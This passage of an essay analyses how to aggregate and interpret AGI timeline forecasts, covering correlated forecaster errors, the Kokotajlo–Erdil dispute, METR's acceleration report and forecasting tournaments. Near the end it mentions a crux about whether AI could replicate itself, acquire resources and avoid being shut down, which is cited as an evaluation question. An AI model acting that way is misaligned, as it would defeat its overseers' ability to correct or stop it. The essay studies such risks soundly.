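- The average depends heavily on who was invited.

Averaging alone is reasonable when none of them holds and the differences look like noise around a shared model.

Asking each group what it would forecast if the other's theory were correct tests whether they have different causal models. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI has a 75% chance of arriving within five years if automated AI research sets off self-reinforcing progress, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. One thinks such progress is 90% likely and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 68% and 12%. A logic tree would show that they disagree only about how likely self-reinforcing progress is. Morgan describes similar work on formaldehyde, in which health experts judged the relative likelihood of different biological models of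 how low doses might cause cancer.

Reporting the groups' forecasts separately matters more when they would lead to different decisions. If a precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, Groups S and L would both take it, and averaging their forecasts does no harm. Similarly, Kokotajlo put the probability of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029 at more than 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%, but they agreed that either probability called for a serious plan. Separate forecasts would be more useful to someone deciding whether to abandon a ten-year project, because abandoning it might make sense at 50% but not at 20%.

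Recalculating the average with a different mix of people shows how much it depends on who was invited. A panel with nine members of Group S and one of Group L would give a 63% chance of AGI within five years, while the reverse mix would give 14%. By contrast, if forecasters within Group S had medians between 2.5 and 3.5 years, their five-year chances would range only from about 64% to 76%, so changing the members could not move the group's average far.

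Grouping forecasters by their reasons is better than grouping them by their dates. The medians in current AI forecasts are spread along a range, so a cut at ten years, for example, would put people with nearly identical views in opposite groups. Profession is also an unreliable guide, as the three environmental economists in Nordhaus's survey show. If forecasters' reasons don't form clear groups, plotting all the individual forecasts is less misleading than reporting two averages.

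### A format for AI timelines

AI timelines seem to meet the third condition, since AI Digest's participants gave much earlier dates than the researchers surveyed in 2023. They also meet the first condition at least partly, given the dispute over self-reinforcing AI research. Anyone publishing timelines for a broad audience should therefore show the groups separately, along with a pooled forecast for readers who need one.

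In the table below, suppose Group S expects AI research to speed itself up and Group L expects bottlenecks to keep progress gradual. The pooled rows use the linear pool, since the groups have different theories:

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group S: research speeds itself up | 70% | 89% | 97% | 3 | 0.8 to 10.8 |
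| Group L: bottlenecks keep progress gradual | 8% | 24% | 50% | 20 | 5.6 to 72 |
| Pool with 25% on Group S | 24% | 40% | 62% | 13.8 | 2.1 to 61 |
| Pool with 50% on Group S | 39% | 56% | 74% | 7.7 | 1.3 to 47 |
| Pool with 75% on Group S | 54% | 73% | 85% | 4.4 | 1.0 to 28 |

A real table would also need the exact milestone, any conditions such as no deliberate slowdown, and the date of the forecasts. It should give the number of people in each group, how the organisers chose them, and the range of medians within each group. With those details, Nordhaus's readers would have known that the 13.0% average came from two natural scientists whose estimates differed by a factor of four.

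The publisher should explain how it chose any weights it recommends, including equal weights. The number of forecasters in each group is a poor reason for any particular weight. Showing results for several weights lets readers see whether the choice affects their decision. For the planner with the 30% threshold, the precaution is worth taking if Group S gets half or three quarters of the weight, but not if it gets a quarter. For someone with a 10% threshold, it is worth taking at all three weights.

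## How much does agreement within a group count as evidence?

Forecasters may agree because they found separate reasons for the same date, or because they all relied on the same few reasons. In the second case, agreement among a hundred people may be only as much evidence as agreement between two independent forecasters. The effective number of forecasters measures this as the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the group's.

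### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same date. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The first term adds up the individual variances, and the second adds rσ² for each forecaster paired with each of the others. If k forecasters had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number:

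k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A group's effective number of independent forecasts never exceeds 1/r, however large the group, where r is the correlation between its members' errors. If each error has variance σ², a part with variance rσ² is shared by the whole group, and averaging cancels only the individual parts. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, so that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.7. The average of a hundred estimates would typically be off by about 10% if the errors were independent, but by a factor of about two if their correlation were 0.5.

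The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated the error a decision-maker would still have after consulting a given number of equally correlated experts, then found how many independent experts would leave the same error. They also derived upper limits on the precision of dependent sources, which they found "tend to be remarkably low". The value of consulting more sources can level off well below the value of knowing the answer, so a planner can't become certain by commissioning more forecasts of the same kind. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the result surprising because it means an extra correlated expert usually adds very little.

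Researchers can measure the loss when they know the right answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

Additional members should therefore change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5 and one forecaster's support for a theory would double the odds on it. If the errors follow a bell curve and all the forecasters report the same thing, a group equivalent to k independent forecasters multiplies the odds by 2ᵏ. Ten forecasters would then multiply the odds by 3.5, and a hundred would multiply them by 3.9. Ten independent forecasters would multiply them by 1,024.

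People don't seem to make this correction instinctively. In *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) ran three studies that varied how strongly the advisers' evidence was correlated. Decision-makers were more confident when the advisers agreed, but their confidence did not change with the correlation.

Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts, because none have resolved. But close agreement among uncertain people suggests r is high. If the members of Group S are right about their own uncertainty, each median has an error variance of about 1. If their medians vary by a factor of only about 1.5 either way, the part of the error specific to each member has a variance of (ln 1.5)² = 0.16. The other 0.84 is shared, so a hundred members would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this shared error would come from events nobody could foresee,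 such as a war over Taiwan, so a high correlation doesn't mean the forecasters copied each other.

### Followers, checkers and users of the same method

Philosophers have studied the same problem without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two rival experts, and whether counting each one's supporters helps. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

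Suppose expert X asserts some claim, and Y then agrees. After taking X's opinion into account, the novice should multiply the odds on the claim by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false).

Y's agreement with X is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. Nor does the agreement of a less obedient follower, who agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

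For example, if expert X asserts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X's assertion multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. Suppose expert Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right, but only half the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.8, for a total of 7.2. If Y were instead independent of X and just as good, the total would be 16.

Y could reach this partial independence by running a separate experiment, or by looking for objections to X's reasons that X had missed. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested that novices could assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often both learned from some third expert, even if neither influenced the other. On this view, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and independent. By the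 formula, five forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.6 independent ones, while a hundred with a correlation of 0.5 count as two.

*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in 2013, which Barnett illustrates in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam where Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence. But if he first considers whether Beth is good at logic, his copying suggests that he judged her to be. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, and concludes that dependent opinions usually provide some extra support.

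Barnett accepts that Chad's answer can be evidence, but argues that this depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it from Beth's. An outsider who doesn't know the result of Chad's check learns something from the copied answer, but one who already knows that Chad trusts Beth learns nothing more, and would have the same evidence if Chad had been ill and missed the exam. Similarly, a respected researcher's judgement that METR's methods are sound is evidence for METR's results. If the researcher then publishes a timeline that follows directly from those results, the timeline isn't additional evidence for them.

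Opinions can be dependent even if nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Even if they have never met, they will all give the same answer, so their answers together are no more evidence than one person's. The same is true of two forecasters who have never spoken but extend the same trend in the same way.

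Some variety within a group doesn't prove independence either. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on a one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. His answers differ from Beth's a sixth of the time, but only because of the die. A forecaster who takes a colleague's median and moves it a year or two for no particular reason is doing much the same.

### How AI forecasters come to share errors

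Many forecasters use the same data, especially METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in November 2026, and the biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic. If METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too high, all six authors' forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

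Shared models have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project's members each choose their own inputs, but they use the same computer model. Until August 2026, that model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which made very fast progress look more likely whatever inputs a member chose.

Forecasters also defer to people they respect. In August Kokotajlo estimated how fast coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower. It was reasonable to listen to them, but an outsider who treats Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts as independent will count part of Lifland's judgement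 twice.

Social pressure is harder to see in a published forecast. A forecaster may find it awkward to say 2050 if their friends have changed careers because they expect AGI by 2030, or to say 2030 if colleagues in their university department regard such dates as hype.

Employers can influence opinions too. 80,000 Hours points out that leaders of AI companies have reasons to promote their work and raise money, and that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to end up in those jobs. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from bias and how much from companies choosing which drugs to study.

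Selection can produce agreement even if nobody influences anyone else. Suppose half of all informed people expect AGI within ten years, and they are nine times as likely as the other half to take jobs in AI safety. Then 90% of people in the field will hold that view. They may have reached it independently before joining, but the 90% reflects who joined as well as the evidence about AI. 80,000 Hours suspects a similar effect among Metaculus users, who seem unusually interested in AI.

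Long-timeline forecasters have their own shared sources of error. Many start from the same base rates, such as how long earlier technologies took to spread or how often predictions of human-level AI have failed. If AI differs from those cases in an important way, all the forecasts that rely on them will be too late. Professional caution could also push forecasts later, because an academic who publicly predicts AGI by 2028 may soon be embarrassed, but will probably have retired before a prediction of 2060 can be checked.

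The long-timeline side has already made at least one large shared error. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could definitely do so by 2024. The survey was large, but its median was still wrong because so many respondents erred in the same direction.

### Three methods, one forecaster

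In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project each forecast when AI would automate coding, making AI coders worth more to the leading AI company than all its human software engineers. Each of them used three methods:

- **Time horizon:** extend METR's trend until AI can complete tasks long enough to imply automated coding. The forecasters saw large weaknesses in this method, because it isn't clear what length that would be, or whether any length would be enough.
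- **Coding uplift:** extend the growth in how much AI speeds up software engineers until it reaches the level expected when coding is automated.
- **Revenue:** use the past relationship between AI capabilities and the leading AI company's revenue, and guess how much the company would be earning when coding is automated.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, so the agreement surprised him. A comparison of real events with the *AI 2027* scenario pointed to a similar date.

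A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much the inputs matter. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the number of months until automated coding is

D × log₂[(uplift when coding is automated − 1)/(uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 when coding is automated, with a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or about May 2028. The date would be September 2027 with a current uplift of 4, the average that Anthropic's staff had reported in April, and spring 2030 with 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound. A forecaster who already had a date in mind could arrive at it without noticing, by choosing inputs that seemed reasonable.

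The three forecasters acknowledged this risk in a footnote, saying they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the inputs. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before choosing inputs for that method. Lifland's opinion also influenced Kokotajlo's doubling time, so Kokotajlo's precautions may not have kept the uplift estimate fully independent of the results.

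The three methods use different measurements (METR's tests, engineers' reports and customers' spending), which could have given very different dates. But all three relied on Kokotajlo's guess about what the world would look like when AI automates coding. They also used the same model to turn that guess into a date, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power and how much AI speeds up research. Many of the underlying measurements came from the same few companies and AI systems.

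Averaging the three methods would reduce the typical error by 42% if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three methods count as 1.5 independent ones, and the reduction is about 18%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 7%. Kokotajlo described the change as only a slight increase in confidence, which is about right if the correlation is high.

This extra confidence came from Kokotajlo's judgement, not from the way the project combined the methods. Each forecaster used a linear pool, a weighted mixture of the methods' results, with the most weight on uplift. If all three methods give the same curve, a linear pool returns that curve, no narrower. Kokotajlo then narrowed the result, while Halstead, using the same model with different inputs, widened it. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, which Halstead reduced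 to 60%, partly to allow for factors the model might have missed.

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* examined estimates of correlations and found that averaging across experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging one expert's answers from several methods. Forecasting automated coding is a very different task, but the result is a reason to prefer adding a second forecaster with a separately built model over adding a fourth method from Kokotajlo.

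Less than three months later, METR's report implied a much larger speed-up than the project's model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions. The surprise shows that the model could be badly wrong about something important even when three methods that relied on it agreed. The August dates for automated coding could still be right, since the surprise concerned the pace of research.

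### Private information at AI companies

People at AI companies may also agree because they have seen the same facts. They work with new systems before the public does and can see how much those systems help with research. 80,000 Hours credits company leaders with this knowledge and considers them among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, even though they were too optimistic.

The effective number doesn't capture this advantage, because it compares a group with one of its own members. Suppose the errors of a hundred insiders have a correlation of 0.8, so the group counts as about 1.25 independent insiders. If their errors are typically half as large as an outsider's, each insider counts as four outsiders, because the value of an estimate is inversely proportional to its error variance. The group then counts as about five independent outsiders. A hundred outsiders with a correlation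 of 0.2 would count as about 4.8, which is nearly the same.

But a group's apparent private knowledge may be partly shared optimism. Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4x in April 2026, while an earlier METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Even so, the difference doesn't show how much of the staff's estimate came from better information and how much from enthusiasm.

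If insiders agree on short timelines because they have good evidence, outsiders should move towards earlier dates when that evidence becomes public. Some did after METR's November report on progress at Anthropic, which suggests that at least part of the insiders' confidence had a factual basis.

Private information is probably most useful for forecasting the next year or two. Insiders who have used an unreleased model may learn a lot about how soon AI will automate coding, but much less about whether chips and electricity will limit progress in the 2030s. Their agreement should therefore count for more as evidence about the early part of a timeline than about the late part.

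### Why headcount is a poor weight

A lasting gap between two large groups is evidence that members of the same group share errors. Suppose Groups S and L each have a hundred members, and each person's error has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. If all the errors were independent, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the actual difference of 1.90, more than 13 times as large, would be practically impossible. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, the standard deviation would be about 1, and a gap of 1.90 would be unusual but believable.

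This argument works only if we group forecasters by something other than their predicted dates, such as their employers or theories of AI progress. If we split 200 independent forecasters into an earlier and a later half, the averages of the two halves would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations even without any shared errors.

The two groups' medians, 3 and 20 years, are almost a factor of seven apart, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 2.6 or more, whatever the true date is. Adding members to either group wouldn't change that. An outsider can learn from the agreement within Group S which date its shared data and assumptions lead to. But the other group's lead to a very different date, so the outsider still has to judge which assumptions are better.

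Suppose Group S has 900 members and Group L has 100, all equally accurate. Weighting by headcount gives a 63% chance of AGI within five years. But if the correlation between members' errors is 0.5 within each group, each group is equivalent to about 2 independent forecasters. The groups should then get nearly equal weight, which gives a 39% chance. If the correlation is 0.8 in Group S and 0.2 in Group L, they are equivalent to 1.25 and 4.8 independent forecasters, and the chance falls to 21%. Nobody knows the real correlations well enough to calculate weights this way, but weighting by headcount would be right only if the errors were independent. Even Adam Elga, who defends giving equal weight to the opinions of equally reliable people, holds that an additional opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of those already considered.

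Under Barnett's test, the most informative opinions are those an outsider would not have predicted. Ege Erdil has long argued for later dates, yet gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029. An outsider who knew only his reputation would probably have guessed a lower figure, so his forecast is a better reason to take short timelines seriously than another early date from someone already known for expecting AGI soon.

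## Why do the two groups disagree, and does debate or new evidence bring them together?

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo why their timelines differ. According to the transcript Patel published, Erdil said they disagree most about whether a software intelligence explosion is coming. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about whether current trends lead to full automation, whether chips, data or experiments will slow progress, and how much the history of earlier technologies should count.

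### A software intelligence explosion

In Erdil's description, an AI company has a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates itself. Better AI systems use that pool more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems. If this loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it peters out, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not rule this out but considers it poorly supported by the evidence so far.

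Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks that after that, progress will more likely than not speed up a lot, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear quickly.

Moderate disagreements about each step can multiply into a large one. Suppose one forecaster gives automated research within three years an 80% chance, and an explosion a 65% chance if that happens. The overall chance is then 52%. A second forecaster who gives the same two steps 50% and 30% gets an overall chance of 15%.

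The second step depends on a race between faster research and harder problems. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. But each new doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

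2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months and r = 1.25, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in just under three years. With r = 0.8, that takes more than twelve years. It is hard to estimate r well enough to tell these cases apart, because companies have been adding chips and staff while improving their algorithms.

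The most direct evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind many of that month's earlier forecasts. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This matters for Kokotajlo's second step because strongly diminishing returns would mean a low r.

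The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

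In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace is good evidence that the loop has started, but much weaker evidence that it will continue for many orders of magnitude, which is what Erdil doubts.

### Whether the trends reach full automation

Short-timeline forecasters can point to trends that have been getting steeper. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that METR's time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted held-out data. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration,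 driven by reasoning models.

Long tasks may also be less of an obstacle than they look. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely split up a month's work and nearly always split up a year's. If that holds for AI, systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others as staff. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a big project benefit from understanding the whole in a way that written instructions don't capture.

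Forecasters with long timelines reply that the trends measure the wrong abilities. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, discussed a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. If people differ little in some ability, evolution has probably optimised it, so it should be hard for AI to match. People differ enormously at chess, and computers needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. By contrast, nearly everyone can assemble furniture or change a plan when something goes wrong, and most jobs depend on abilities like these. If this is right, rapid progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do ordinary work.

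At the time, Erdil's example of slow progress was an AI system that took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in Pokémon, although it had read plenty of guides to the game. By November 2026, Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam within the next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040.

Patel agrees with sceptics that current AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that well-specified coding is a small part of the economy. But the short-timeline argument requires only that AI get very good at AI research, where progress is easy to measure, and that this research then produce systems that are good at everything else. In Patel's scenario, one year brings as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. So two people can agree about what AI does badly today and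 still have timelines that differ by decades, if one expects AI research to be automated first and the other expects automation to proceed job by job.

Productivity data don't settle the disagreement, because they have become hard to collect. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and had tripled their speed. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. That is steady growth, far short of an explosion, but people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

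Experiments should be more reliable, but METR (2026) reported in February that its newest one no longer gave a reliable signal. More developers were refusing to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour had also changed who took part. It was also hard to measure how long each task took when people ran several AI agents at once.

### Chips, data and experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips may limit research however many AI researchers there are. Suppose, in the simple model, that doubling software efficiency speeds up research by a factor of only √2 because experiments become the bottleneck. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.25, the thousandfold improvement takes 15 years instead of three. Erdil makes a similar point about science in general. He argues that mathematics is one input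 to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it wouldn't suddenly produce many new technologies.

Lifland and colleagues think current evidence counts against a tight bottleneck. They inferred from METR's report a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress, which is a much bigger effect than making Anthropic's staff 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so if experiments were the main constraint, even a large gain in staff productivity would speed up overall progress only slightly.

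More chips could also have produced the recent acceleration without any feedback loop. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model might have been above the trend because of an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. In the November assessment, according to Lorica, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, at least for Anthropic, though they were less sure how much of it was due to AI.

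The dispute about data is partly about who has to supply it. Cindy Wu, responding to an essay by Patel, argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can be trained on without gaming them, and that this needs expensive data. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers filtered it better and made better synthetic data. If AI can automate AI research, it can probably automate this work too.

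This addresses the worry about text better than the worry about ordinary jobs. Filtering web pages doesn't produce records of people running a warehouse or managing a difficult client. Erdil and Matthew Barnett both discussed the shortage of data for tasks where AI has to act over long periods.

### How much history should count

Before studying AI, Erdil would have guessed that the world economy was about 200 years away from growing by 30% a year, because nothing like that had ever happened. Matthew Barnett, starting from a similar "outside view", would have said the late 21st century. Neither estimate is unreasonable given only the history of economic growth, but they lead to very different forecasts even after both people see the same news.

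One reason to rely on history is that AI predictions have a poor record. Old technologies also persist for longer than people expect, and the last few difficult cases can take a long time to solve, as they did with self-driving cars. But past technologies didn't do research. If the main reason for expecting fast progress is that AI improves AI, the spread of electricity or the internet may be a poor guide.

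In Bayesian terms, historical base rates set the starting odds. To reach even 50%, someone who starts with a 1% chance of AGI within five years needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't.

### Why one observation moves people by different amounts

A person updates on news about AI by multiplying their odds on a theory by a likelihood ratio, P(observation | theory is true) / P(observation | theory is false), just as they would when a second expert agrees.

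Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion within three years a 50% chance and another gives it 15%, roughly like Kokotajlo and Erdil. They agree that a report that AI research has doubled its pace has a 60% chance of appearing if the explosion is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. When the report appears, each multiplies their odds of an explosion by 3, so the first goes from 50% to 75% and the second from 15% to 35%. Both now think an explosion is more likely, but the gap between them has grown from 35 points to 40. A third forecaster who began at 1% would move only to 3%.

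People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Suppose the 15% forecaster thinks that, even without an explosion, a company's results on tasks with clear answers would have a 50% chance of showing a doubled pace. The ratio is then 1.2, and the forecast rises only to about 17%. This forecaster takes the report into account but has a different view of what it measures.

An observation has the most effect when it contradicts what someone expected, as METR's report did for the AI Futures Project. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gave such a report a 4% chance, and gives 10% to a faster one, which had put the chance at 40%. After the report, the faster model has a 53% chance of being right:

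(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.53.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants went through four stages, refining their own forecasts and then working in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Because long-range questions can't be scored for decades, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

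For one question, both groups forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

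Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters closer to each other, reducing the standard deviation of their median dates by 38%. Among the AI experts it rose by 35%, but only nine of them answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase. The two groups' medians were still 14 years apart when the tournament closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Many of the teams' written arguments also appear in the current debate. They supported early dates by citing impressive recent progress and the possibility that scaling up models would keep working. They supported later dates by citing the need for new breakthroughs, a shortage of training data and the poor record of past AI forecasts. Both groups had access to these arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't easily explain the gap.

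Some of the gap may not have reflected stable opinions. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and 75% by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives roughly 40% for 2070. A survey afterwards used a definition based on cheap AI fully replacing human labour, and superforecasters gave 13% for 2070, while AI experts gave 20%. The groups nearly agreed on that question, and both were far more sceptical than their earlier answers implied.

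### Eight weeks of structured debate

Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had not engaged with each other for long enough, or that it had lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

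The sceptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, and the concerned participants for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the calls had a moderator. The project generated about 250 ideas for cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed forecasts on four.

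Participants were mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is a question about risk rather than dates. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused only part of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, by their own account. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so both had understood the arguments and remained unconvinced.

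Questions about timelines produced both close agreement and some of the largest gaps:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
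| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |

The sceptics' view of the intervening centuries helps reconcile the first and third rows. They expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people and progress in robotics to be slow, and they thought companies or governments might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up further AI progress, and thought it could act in the world through people and computer systems without needing robots. The groups mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how much would follow from it and how soon.

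The researchers ranked the cruxes by how much learning each answer would be expected to reduce disagreement. The top-ranked crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would reduce that gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%.

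That average combines opposite effects. One member of the pair, given the alias Yael, would go up from 22.9% to 30.5% if METR found these abilities, and down to 19.4% if it didn't. The other, Blake, would stay near 0.2% either way. Finding them would therefore widen the gap, and most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that nothing alarming happens by 2030.

Another question, close to the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. The concerned group gave this a 16.5% chance. The question was one of the better cruxes, but it would close only about 1.4% of the gap for a typical pair.

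The Forecasting Research Institute partly explains these low numbers by arguing that if one answerable question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The two groups also differed on matters beyond AI. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

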